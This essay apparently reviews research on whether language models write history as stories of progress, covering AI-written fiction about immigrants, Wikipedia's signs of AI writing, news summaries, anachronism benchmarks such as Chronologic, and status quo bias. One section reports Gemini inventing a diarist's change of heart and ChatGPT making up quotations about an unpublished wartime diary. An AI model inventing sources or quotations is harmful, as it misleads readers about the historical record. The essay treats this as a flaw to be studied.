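Fiction about immigrants is closer to social history, because its characters stand for real groups whose experiences historians have studied. Liu and colleagues summarize a 2026 study in which Torsa Ghosal and two co-authors examined stories that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about noncitizens in the United States. The stories tended to follow the "hero's journey", a plot in which someone enters an unfamiliar world, overcomes trials and is changed for the better. In these stories, the hero arrives in America, works hard, earns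 a good living and fits in.

The researchers collected stories for seven months, using four kinds of prompt. One character recurred, a young Ukrainian woman named Anya who finds happiness by opening a bakery. The stories dealt much less with trauma, immigrants without legal status, or people who weren't white.

Some immigrants did open successful bakeries, but by common estimates about a third of the Europeans who moved to the United States in the early twentieth century later went back. Some had always planned to return with their savings, and others had failed to find steady work. If a model wrote a thousand stories about immigrants in 1910 and nearly all the characters stayed and prospered, a historian could cite shipping and census records as evidence that the set was biased, but fiction rarely has such a clear standard of comparison.

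*Generative AI and migration narratives* identifies a wider range of characters, with four recurring types: the migrant as victim, the resilient migrant, the rescuing charity and the bureaucratic state. In the stories, migrants are still judged by how well they integrate, how much they deserve help and how grateful they are, but a victim facing an unhelpful bureaucracy doesn't fit the hero's journey. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this, since the wording of a request limited the kinds of story the models told.

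A prompt can change the plot completely. In *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, Ghosal (2026) asked ChatGPT for stories about migrants, in English and Bengali, that would make readers angry. The stories used similar, loosely connected episodes to show that a character was innocent or corrupt, and they encouraged readers to side with the victims of economic and cultural conflict. A hopeful plot is therefore something like a default, which ChatGPT used when the prompt left the choice open. Most people who ask a chatbot about history don't specify a plot.

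### Legacies and future prospects

Evidence about nonfiction is plentiful but much less systematic. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup have been looking for chatbot text in Wikipedia since late 2023, and Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists the patterns they look for, with examples from articles and drafts.

A common sign is a claim that something minor was important or left a lasting mark. One article described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another explained that Spanish colonists had changed the name of a Philippine town from Bakunutan to Bacnotan, but still said that this etymology highlighted the community's resistance and "the transformative power of unity".

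Some of the examples suggest improvement as well as importance. In a passage on African American history, the legacy of the civil rights movement shapes families today, and inequality leads to "both challenges and innovations", which inspire a commitment to social change. The passage mentions the harm and something good that came of it in the same sentence. This makes it a short redemptive account, without identifying who caused the inequality or any particular innovation.

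The editors also describe a standard closing passage that begins with a sentence such as "Despite its success, the Panama Canal faces challenges" and ends with vague praise or speculation about how future projects might help. In the canal's case, the projects were automated navigation and further expansion. This kind of ending extends the story past the last known event, so no known fact can contradict its optimism.

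Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, recommends part of the list to undergraduates as a catalog of shallow analysis. That seems right for history, because a writer who asserts an event's legacy without tracing it can skip explaining how the event affected later ones, as Macaulay did when he placed the "germ" of later laws in 1689.

According to the guide, older models such as GPT-4 wrote more blatantly positive text, while newer ones are more subtly positive and avoid obvious superlatives. The guide's list of words typical of models in 2023 and early 2024 includes "tapestry" and "testament", while its much shorter list for models since mid-2025 includes "highlighting" and "emphasizing". A researcher who measured inflated importance by counting "pivotal" would find an improvement that might only be a change of vocabulary.

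### What a field guide can show

The editors wrote the guide to help people recognize chatbot text, not to measure how chatbots write. Suppose 5% of AI-written articles and 0.5% of human-written ones ended by praising an enduring legacy. Such an ending would be a useful sign of AI writing because it would be ten times as common in the AI articles, but 95% of those articles wouldn't contain it. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the editors as saying they had observed the patterns over "many thousands of instances", but the guide gives no rates for these endings.

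The examples may not be typical either. People who paste chatbot text into Wikipedia often want to prove that a company, a town or a relative deserves an article, and some may have asked the chatbot to stress the subject's importance. Editors notice text that fits the list and are likely to miss AI text that doesn't. They usually can't tell which model or prompt produced a passage. The guide also cites research in which heavy users of language models recognized AI-written articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance.

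The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* explains that models learned from Wikipedia and other human writing, so people sometimes use these phrases too. Local history pamphlets, for example, often describe a railway station as having enduring significance. The article advises editors to look for several signs together.

The editors also attribute the pattern to the training text. The web mostly describes well-known people in positive, important-sounding terms, so a model may drop an unusual fact, such as that someone invented the first train-coupling device, and call the person "a revolutionary titan of industry" instead. This is plausible, but the editors haven't tested it. If they are right, models should inflate the importance of obscure subjects more than famous ones, because the training text contains fewer specific facts about obscure subjects.

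### Summaries of the news

Summaries offer a cleaner test because the source fixes the events and the model can only choose among them. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries by 27 models for framing, meaning emphasis and omission that steer how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often had a higher rate of framing than human-written ones, particularly on science and public health. But the study recorded only whether a summary contained framing, not its direction, so "vaccine breakthrough" and "vaccine scare" would both count.

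*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports how the tone of summaries differed from their sources for four models, including GPT-3.5. In summaries of news interviews, the two most common shifts were from neutral to negative, in 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries depending on the model, and from negative to neutral, in at least 8.9%. In summaries of product reviews, the shifts mostly toned down praise. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models turned positive reviews into neutral summaries 6% to 7% of the time, and a small Microsoft model did so 21% of the time.

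These results are evidence against the idea that language models make everything they write more positive. The review summaries were more muted than their sources, and the news summaries were about as likely to become gloomier as milder. The shift from negative to neutral is still a concern for historians because it could soften an account of a massacre, but praise for an inventor or a reformer would presumably fade in the same way.

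The models were old and mostly small, and a single label for the tone of a whole summary can't show whether a hopeful last line follows three grim ones. Interviews and product reviews may also have little plot. The study is therefore better evidence about how cheerful the summaries are overall than about how they end.

### From fiction to history

Liu and colleagues found that research on how models generate stories deals almost entirely with fiction and stories written for experiments. They list how historians give events a plot as one subject for future work. Most of what we know so far about models' endings comes from stories in which nothing constrained the ending.

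A model writing about history can't change what happened, as it could in fiction, but it can choose where to end the account. In 1921, a white mob burned down Greenwood, a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. An account could end that summer, with thousands of people homeless and nobody punished for the attack. It could end a few years later, after residents had rebuilt much of the district, or around 1970, after urban renewal and a new highway had cleared much of it again. It could also continue to 2001, when a state commission recommended reparations, or to 2024, when Oklahoma's Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by the last two survivors.

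All five endings are accurate, but only the rebuilding and the commission are hopeful. A model that writes history the way GPT-4 writes fiction might well favor those two.

There are several reasons to doubt that the habit carries over from film plots to history. Models learned to write history from encyclopedias, textbooks and articles, so when asked for an explanation they may follow the conventions for endings in those texts instead. The scope of a question also often limits where the answer should stop. A good answer to "What caused the Tulsa massacre?" covers the events before it and might never reach the rebuilding. Finally, the film study followed one main character, while a history of Greenwood has thousands. Some rebuilt, others left for good, and as many as 300 may have died. A model would have to choose a protagonist, such as "the community", before it could use the plot of a person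 who falls into a hole and climbs out.

That last difficulty is smaller than it looks, because writers often make a community the hero. "Greenwood rose from the ashes" is an ordinary sentence in a newspaper feature. Some evidence also suggests that models fall back on storytelling when they lack facts. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sui and others, who found that models' made-up answers read more like stories than accurate answers did. The invented dam failure in the museum label about Kyshtym, which ended with a lesson about safety, fits this pattern. If the pattern is general, models should be less likely to impose a plot from elsewhere on a famous event than on an obscure one.

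The habit seems most likely to carry over where facts and questions constrain a writer least. A request to "tell me about" an event leaves open where the account should end, as does a commemorative speech. Even a tightly worded explanation often has room in its last two or three sentences for a remark on legacy, lessons or the work still to be done. There is therefore stronger reason to expect a hopeful last paragraph than a hopeful plot throughout.

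A rewriting task would help to separate the two, because the model would start with someone else's account of the events. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revise 300 personal narratives under three kinds of instruction. These asked for a general improvement, only a rewrite, or a revision that preserved the writer's voice. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, but the same design would work for plots. Researchers could supply histories of Greenwood that stop in 1921 and count how often each model adds the rebuilding, the commission or a lesson for today. If models made these additions mainly when asked to improve the text, that would suggest that they treat a hopeful ending as part of good writing.

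## Present-day assumptions in accounts of earlier periods

An account of the past can rely on present-day assumptions even when it doesn't claim that anything improved. Historians distinguish several kinds of presentism, but research on language models has mostly dealt with anachronism, in which a writer gives people knowledge, words or attitudes from a later time. Most of these studies ask a model to write as someone from the past, so they apply only indirectly when a student asks a model to explain enclosure. The student wants modern English and modern knowledge of harvests and wages, but the explanation also has to report what landowners and laborers thought. A model that can't imitate a writer from 1913 without anachronism may have similar trouble describing one.

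### Continuing a book from 1913

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, with their dates, and told it to continue them in the same style. They then dated the results with a second model, which they had trained to guess when a text was published. Its guesses peaked in the early twentieth century for genuine passages but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o more examples didn't reduce the distance between the two sets of guesses, which was 0.31 with one example and 0.35 with twenty, where zero means that the sets have the same distribution.

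One of the 1913 passages discusses film projectors and then "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o continued it with a small progress narrative, writing that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and that photographers had traditionally struggled with harsh natural light and intrusive flash. The 1913 author was enthusiastic too, and had just praised the new projectors for preventing eye fatigue, but GPT-4o wrote as if looking back on a change that the author was only starting to describe. The paper includes the continuation to illustrate style, and nobody has counted how many of the others follow the same pattern.

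The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914. It continued the same passage with instructions about exposure times and temperatures. The instructions are muddled, but GPT-1914's continuations generally had the right style, with a distance of only 0.006. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked just as well on this test. GPT-4o-mini had a distance of 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages.

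The dating model probably relied on rough features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also used human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beriberi, a vitamin-deficiency disease that doctors at the time often blamed on a fungus. Another, from 1913, described a richly colored sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had models answer as a writer of the time would. Three experts judged 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of those from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. The experts found the task difficult and didn't rate any genuine passages, so it is hard to say how good 80% is. The ratings also don't reflect disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which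 appeared in up to a fifth of some models' answers.

In a second test, which was easier to interpret, new experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the genuine one. They succeeded 56% of the time, chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and rarely chose the other two. With random guessing, each answer would have been picked about 25% of the time, so fine-tuning produced a fairly good imitation that experts could still often detect.

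None of these tests recorded whether an answer implied improvement, and a description of a gray, airless sunrise in a text from 1913 does not imply it. Removing anachronism could produce more progress narratives. Underwood and colleagues mention that descriptions of non-European places in this period tended to turn into racial generalizations, and many European writers of the time called empire a civilizing mission. A model that imitated these writers perfectly would probably describe the conquest of Africa as an advance more often than GPT-4o does.

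### Overdoing the past

Newer models are much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, and books from Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Some questions require the model to fill in a missing phrase or sentence. Others test facts as people knew them at the time, or check whether a model declines a question that nobody could have answered then. The hardest require a new passage or line of dialogue that fits a described context.

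One of these questions is how central Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, to be answered as Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian, would have in 1922. Basu's answer was that Indians had introduced it themselves, and that the Hindu College was founded long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. The test includes, as a wrong answer, an 1882 government commission's statement that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale". Both statements are authentic, but a model that chose the commission's would be giving a view that Basu did not hold.

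For the writing tasks, a judging model compared each answer with genuine passages and with wrong answers of varying quality. The researchers set the scale so that genuine passages would average 90. They also estimated how far the style of each model's answers was from the style of the intended date.

| Model | Writing tasks | Knowledge and inference | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79 years too modern |
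| Talkie 1930 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 28 years too modern |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 7 years too modern |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 7 years too modern |
| GPT-6-Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4 years too modern |

Talkie 1930, which was trained only on text written before 1930, had trouble following the instructions but still wrote more convincing period passages than GPT-4o. The newer commercial models did better than Talkie, even though their training text extends past 1930. They also used the context given with each question. When Underwood and colleagues attached the wrong contexts to the questions, GPT-5.4's score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which would not have happened if it had written in the same vaguely Victorian voice every time.

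The researchers used Claude models as judges, so they did not score Claude. Six human readers agreed with the scoring of the writing tasks in 69% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with one another. The sources are published books and similar records, mostly from educated people. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could represent the views of a laborer who lost access to common land.

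A different method favored Talkie. For models with downloadable weights, the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the genuine answer with the probability it assigned to wrong ones. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they assigned higher probability to modern wording than to authentic wording. In an 1888 medical textbook, the contraction of the heart is "the real cause" of blood flow. A current model's wording is "the primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. The difference can affect meaning, since "real cause" implies that there is only one cause and "primary driver" does not. A model that paraphrased the textbook this way would make the textbook author's view of causation seem more cautious than the original wording supports.

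The best models now tend to make the opposite mistake. According to Underwood and colleagues, they exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not, and women can become excessively pious. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because reasoning models shown their own failed answers beside genuine passages picked the genuine one between 71% and 84% of the time.

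Exaggerating how different the past was is more relevant to progress narratives than ordinary anachronism is, because a story of progress needs a gap between past and present. Caricature widens that gap, while GPT-4o's modern-sounding passages narrowed it. A reader who meets only meek and pious Victorian women may think better of the present than the evidence warrants, which is the complacency Lynn Hunt complained of. But a stray "thou" doesn't make the present look better, a reader could find the piety admirable, and *Chronologic* doesn't count how often models caricature the past or in which direction. Such a count could start with questions like the one about Macaulay, since a researcher could check whether models that miss the intended view tend to give the official one instead.

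### A sailor who knew it was 1492

Writers of historical fiction can also give characters knowledge of later events that only the writers could have. Kindenberg (2024), in *ChatGPT-Generated and Student-Written Historical Narratives*, compared three stories by eighth-grade students near Stockholm with six by the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. The stories were about Columbus, Magellan's voyage and the Spanish conquest of the Incas. ChatGPT wrote two versions for each topic, the second after Kindenberg asked for more developed answers.

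In one of the revised versions, an inhabitant of the Inca Empire says that silver from Potosí linked global markets and altered "the very course of global history". Kindenberg coded this as an anachronism because the narrator couldn't have known it. He found no factual errors or presentism in ChatGPT's stories. The one story he considered presentist was by a student, who made the emperor Atahualpa a beloved ruler and had Incas resisting single-handedly, as in a Hollywood action film. Kindenberg is less precise in his discussion section, where he attributes presentism, anachronism and factual errors to ChatGPT and the students together. A reader who skipped the results could easily conclude that he had found ChatGPT judging the past by modern values.

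Kindenberg quotes another revised story for its detached tone, but it has a similar problem. A sailor leaving Palos with Columbus in August 1492 writes in his journal that the day marks "a pivotal juncture in history". Skinner calls this mistake the mythology of prolepsis, as when historians describe Petrarch as climbing a mountain to open the Renaissance. The request for deeper analysis may have encouraged it, since a diary written on the day has no natural place for long-term consequences. One student solved this by having the narrator look back thirty years later, when he could plausibly know about Spain's conquests, but ChatGPT never tried that.

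Nine stories are far too few to compare ChatGPT with students in general, and the version of ChatGPT is old. But the examples show that an account can contain hindsight without presenting history as progress. The sailor's remark presents his voyage as important without calling it good. ChatGPT's Inca stories are also full of hindsight, but they are stories of decline that describe smallpox, deceit and forced conversion.

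### A diary that Gemini made up

Language models writing with hindsight can also give an invented person a complete change of heart. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots about a diary that isn't available online. The diarist, whom Sand calls Setsuko S., was a 16-year-old evacuated to the Japanese countryside during the Second World War. In August 1944 she read a newspaper report about Japanese civilians who had killed themselves as American troops took the island of Saipan. She ended her entry hoping to become "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice in Saipan".

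Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, asked what Setsuko had said about Saipan. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no verifiable sources on the diary. ChatGPT made up quotations. Gemini wrongly described her as a typist on Saipan, took an opening line from a Japanese soldier's diary, and reported that her writing moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment" as American ships filled the horizon.

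Gemini's Setsuko comes to see the war roughly as most readers do now, whereas the real Setsuko was resolving to be more devoted. If a model often did this, its users would read about a past in which ordinary people adopted the modern view as soon as they saw the facts, and they would have less chance to understand the many who didn't. Butterfield made a similar complaint when he accused Whig historians of making Luther too modern. The invented diary still isn't a clear progress narrative, because it describes a battle that ends in defeat and mass death. A coder would probably mark it as a decline in which one person learns something.

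Sand's test shows that a current chatbot can invent such a plot with no source behind it, and that a reader without the diary would have trouble noticing. It can't show how often this happens or whether Gemini produces plots of disillusionment more often than others, and Sand himself is reluctant to generalize from one quick search. The question assumed that the diary existed and said something about Saipan, which encouraged the chatbots to accept both assumptions. Sand points out that most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so Gemini may have copied the usual plot of those accounts. Some Japanese civilians did lose faith in the war, so the guess might have been right for another diary.

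A larger test could use forty unpublished wartime diaries. If a chatbot described thirty of the writers as disillusioned when only ten were, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The diaries should come from both winning and losing countries, since disillusionment is an obvious guess for someone whose side lost.

Sand's own lesson has a fairly hopeful ending. He doesn't want his students to take Setsuko for a permanent nationalist, so he tells them that by 1946 she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who later helped pay for her to go to college. But he has evidence for these later events, and he doesn't read them into what she wrote in 1944.

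### Siding with whatever exists

A model can also favor the present when it isn't writing about the past. In "Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice" (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested whether chatbots prefer existing policies. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each, and presented every dilemma once as a new plan and once as a plan already in force. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models answered yes for 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones.

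In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers to the policy questions, and little of the variation depended on which chatbot answered. The researchers found no clear status quo bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

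In the turbine example, the chatbot turns down both proposals, so a habit of saying no would produce the same pair of answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models had that habit and also preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. This habit can't explain every result, though, because when the question was whether to proceed with an existing plan, it would have made the finding less likely.

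People have this bias as well. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it was already in place. The models may have picked up this preference from human writing. It is sometimes reasonable, since repealing a policy has drawbacks, and the policy's existence is some evidence that someone once thought it through.

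Preferring a policy because it exists resembles what Butterfield called the ratification of the present, but it lacks the other features of Whig history. A chatbot that tells a staffer to keep the pause for birds isn't claiming that the policy is better than what came before it, that anyone was working toward it, or that its opponents stood in the way of progress. The two attitudes can also conflict, because Whig historians praised people who overturned existing arrangements. In 1688, an adviser with status quo bias would have told Parliament to keep James II.

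The finding would bear more directly on history if models approved of changes because they had happened. To test this, a researcher could invent a country whose government is considering whether to divide its common land into private farms, and ask a model for advice. In a second version, the government divided the land a century ago, with the same gains and losses that the first version predicted, and the researcher asks the model to explain what happened. A model that usually advised against the division but then described it as an improvement would be approving of it because it had happened. The two requests would need to be made in separate conversations, so that the model's advice could not influence its explanation.

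## Progress stories in the texts models learn from

Language models may tell stories of progress because the people who wrote their training text did, even if nobody at an AI company preferred hopeful endings.

A model can also favor progress stories more than its sources do. Suppose 60% of the pages explaining enclosure describe it as an improvement, 25% describe it as a decline, and the rest are mixed. A base model that had learned these pages perfectly, and picked each word at random according to its probability, would produce the three kinds of account in about those proportions. If it always picked the most likely word instead, it might describe enclosure as an improvement every time.

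Chatbots normally keep some randomness, but post-training still narrows their output by leaving fewer likely ways to continue a text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the size of this narrowing at each stage for two Olmo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example answers caused a 42.3% drop and preference training a 20.5% drop. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect (25.6% against 14.9%).

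*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines generative monoculture as model output that varies less than the human writing available for the same task. This narrowing does not inherently favor stories of progress. If most pages about the Irish famine told a story of loss, it would make a model's accounts more uniformly bleak. Training text can therefore explain progress-narrative bias only if it already leans toward progress more than historians do.

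Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text also can't separate facts about the world from writers' habits. His example is the word "nurse". A nurse is a healthcare worker by definition, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It would be wrong to guess who at a party is a nurse by looking for dresses, but in training all three are just patterns in text. Similarly, a model learns that Parliament passed enclosure acts in the same way it learns that writers often put "enclosure" near "improvement", though only the first is a fact about enclosure. Resnik's argument applies equally to gloomy habits, so we can't use it to predict which way a model will lean.

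### Textbooks and encyclopedias

School textbooks are the best-known source of progress narratives. In *The Last Innocents*, the sociologist James Loewen recalls co-writing a history of Mississippi that the state rejected for its schools until he and others sued and won a court order in 1980. He came to believe that Mississippi had only exaggerated a national problem, and studied twelve common high school textbooks for *Lies My Teacher Told Me* (1995). In that book he complains that "every problem has already been solved or is about to be solved", as quoted in *Selections from Lies My Teacher Told Me*. He also says the textbooks leave out conflict and anything that might reflect badly on the national character.

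If Loewen is right, American students were reading progress narratives and sanitized ones in the same books. But he read those books as a critic, they are now more than thirty years old, and he doesn't count how many chapters fit his complaint.

Textbooks can become less celebratory and still tell a story of progress. Koganzon (2026), in *Teaching the Revolution*, describes how American textbooks in the twentieth century stopped presenting the Revolution as a triumph and came to present it as, at best, a fumbling step toward gradual progress that would reach its full potential only centuries later. The newer account is more critical of the founders, but it fits Butterfield's description of Whig history better because it judges them by how far they had come toward the present. Walsh (2021), in a master's thesis on required textbooks at the University of North Texas, argues that adding more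 diverse people to a textbook can leave its "progressive master narrative" in place.

In an American Historical Association survey of more than 2,100 teachers, 30% said it was not at all important to present US history as a "consistent fulfillment of the promises of the nation's founding". The only goal that met more opposition was helping students see the role of God in the nation's history. Still, the 30% figure implies that most teachers gave the story of fulfillment at least some importance.

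There is less research on progress narratives in encyclopedias, though old ones contain clear examples. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on civilization describes humanity rising from savagery through barbarism. The edition is out of copyright, so copies are widespread online, and early Wikipedia editors used much of its text. Wikipedia has since replaced or rewritten much of this material. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia still has a Western skew and underrepresents the Global South. That skew affects whose history gets written, but it doesn't show that the articles present history as progress.

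Textbooks probably make up a tiny share of any model's training text, but they may matter more than their share suggests, because revision notes, lesson plans and student essays repeat their content. These are also short explanations for someone who doesn't know the subject, which is what people usually ask a chatbot for.

### Histories of loss

Models also read a great deal of history that describes decline or injustice. Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* is free online, and so is Karl Marx's *Capital*, which describes enclosure as the theft of the people's land. The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", and many essays quote him. *NAS Publishes New Report Analyzing American History Textbooks*, from the conservative National Association of Scholars, criticizes advanced textbooks as too political and says basic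 ones need more narrative thrust to keep them from becoming "identical checklists".

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized particular books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least one in a thousand. Most of the 14 models had not memorized most of the 200 books in the main experiments, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

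Researchers could use this method to compare how well a model has memorized Macaulay, a set of school textbooks, and Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, which tells the country's history from the losers' side. The comparison would measure the model's exposure to these texts but not their influence on it, since a model that can recite *1984* doesn't necessarily write like Orwell. It would still be better than guessing at the balance between such texts, which nobody has counted. Even a count of the whole web might mislead, because a question such as "What was enclosure?" resembles a revision guide's heading much more than anything in Marx, and so may prompt an answer in the style of a revision guide.

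### Changing the language

If the slant in a model's accounts comes from national writing, it should change with the language of the question. Transylvania passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, and the Treaty of Trianon confirmed the transfer in 1920. Romania's national holiday celebrates the union, while many Hungarians remember Trianon as a catastrophe. A model trained on both traditions should therefore describe the transfer as a fulfillment in Romanian and as a loss in Hungarian. If its accounts ended hopefully in both languages, national writing would be a poor explanation for the slant.

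The closest evidence comes from *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*. With advice from a medievalist, the researchers wrote 14 statements about disputed points and put them to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models answered yes or no, gave a rating from 1 to 10, and wrote an essay of up to 500 words.

The models' answers to some statements hardly differed between languages. For example, the models nearly always gave the same answer about whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. But agreement with the overall consensus fell to 0.38 in Hungarian on whether Transylvania had been predominantly Romanian in 1918, and to 0.15 in Russian on whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to the people's welfare were "irrefutable". With 13 models, these scores would correspond to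 five and two models siding with the consensus, respectively.

The Ceaușescu statement is close to a progress narrative because it credits a dictator with improving people's lives. But the score measures distance from the consensus, so it doesn't by itself show whether the Russian answers were more favorable to him.

Another test statement is that Michael the Brave was pursuing a national goal of uniting all Romanians when he brought Wallachia, Transylvania and Moldavia under his rule in 1600. Many historians would call this an anachronism, a fault that Butterfield and Skinner both described, because it gives a prince of 1600 the program of nineteenth-century nationalists. Romanian and Hungarian answers diverged on this statement more than on most others. The same event can therefore look like a step toward national unity in one language and not in another, as the training-text explanation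 predicts.

The researchers attribute such differences to the text available in each language, but they didn't test this. Models may also be worse at Hungarian, or may adjust an answer to suit the likely nationality of the person asking. Some of the variation is chance. When the researchers asked the same yes-or-no question four times, the answer changed at least once in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, depending on the language. The main results concern agreement with single claims, so we don't know whether the essays told stories of progress.

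Comparing models from different countries is another, less reliable way to look for national influence. In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal had three American and three Chinese models fill in a table about five countries from 1600 to 2000. The Chinese models tended to attribute the power of elites to force, while the American ones emphasized wealth and the management of opinion.

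One of the American models, R1 1776, is a version of China's DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity modified to remove censorship. The two models share nearly all their training text, yet their answers on elite power had a correlation of only 0.34, so different training text can't explain much of that gap. A difference in political outlook can't explain all of it either, since their answers on the size of each country's territory had a correlation of only 0.27. Each model filled in the table once, so some of these differences may be noise. In Bladon and Bent's comparison, most base models were close to neutral between countries, and the national leanings appeared after post-training.

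### When models agree

Models that learned from similar web pages should give similar accounts of history. Celli and Spathoulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, tested this with 106 short descriptions of decades in places such as ancient Rome, Mexico and China. Three models and three Italian students assigned each decade to a phase in a cycle of growth and crisis. On a chance-adjusted scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.330 and the students 0.091. With a simpler scheme of rise, apex and decline, three other students agreed with each other slightly more than the same models did (0.253 against 0.228).

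The models could have agreed more on the longer scheme because they shared training text or because they followed instructions more closely. The scheme had strict rules about which phase could follow which. The students broke the rule against two crises in a row 11 times, and the models broke it three times.

In the study's most striking result, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the 1960s in China "growth" under one scheme and "rise" under the other, even though the description mentioned chaos, economic decline and millions of people purged or persecuted. All the students and Gemini 1.5 Flash called the decade a crisis or a decline.

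Two models labeled the Cultural Revolution a period of growth, which could look like progress bias, but Celli and Spathoulas count "crisis" as the biased answer. They argue that the theory behind the longer scheme, along with Chinese historians, treats the decade as growth because a new culture created social cohesion. Many historians of China would reject that description. The instructions also defined growth partly by a new culture and social cohesion, and said that growth must follow a crisis. A model that had labeled the 1950s a crisis therefore had to choose growth next, regardless of how the decade was described. The result shows how a theory of history can force a hopeful label onto a disaster, but not that the models would have chosen that label on their own.

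There is also evidence that models have not all absorbed the same history. When Saeed and Razniewski had three families of models build encyclopedias from memory, the families shared only 7.3% of their subjects. But this figure measures which articles the models wrote, and encyclopedias with different entries could still have the same kind of narrative.

### Before and after post-training

An assistant's answers alone can't show where its habits came from. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models inherit the conventions of written stories, including the convention that conflict ends in insight or transformation. Its evidence includes a test in which models played virtuous characters well and villains badly. But the researchers who ran that test mainly attributed the difference to safety training, which happens after a model is trained on the stories.

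Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can separate the two explanations, because both learned from the same text but only one has had preference training. If the base model already leans toward progress, the text is the likely source. If the lean appears only after post-training, post-training is the likely source. The questions have to be neutral, because a hopeful question could produce a hopeful answer from the post-trained version alone. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training increased agreement with a user's stated view in all four sets of open models it tested. Including an older base model also helps, since *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models may have learned from other models' output.

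The best evidence for the training-text explanation concerns errors of judgment. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own set of example answers, and trained each model separately on each set. They measured 32 biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The trained models' biases were more similar when they shared a base model than when they shared examples. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by examples scored 0.028. Both scores are low, and none of the swaps tested preference training. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a lean toward progress in historical explanations depends more on the base model or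 on the examples.

Results on tone point more toward post-training. Wu and colleagues collected human-written Goodreads reviews of 742 books, had models review the same books, and calculated the share of books whose reviews were almost uniformly positive.

| Source of the reviews | Books with almost uniformly positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, trained on example conversations | 44.7% |
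| Llama 2 Chat, with preference training | 82.1% |

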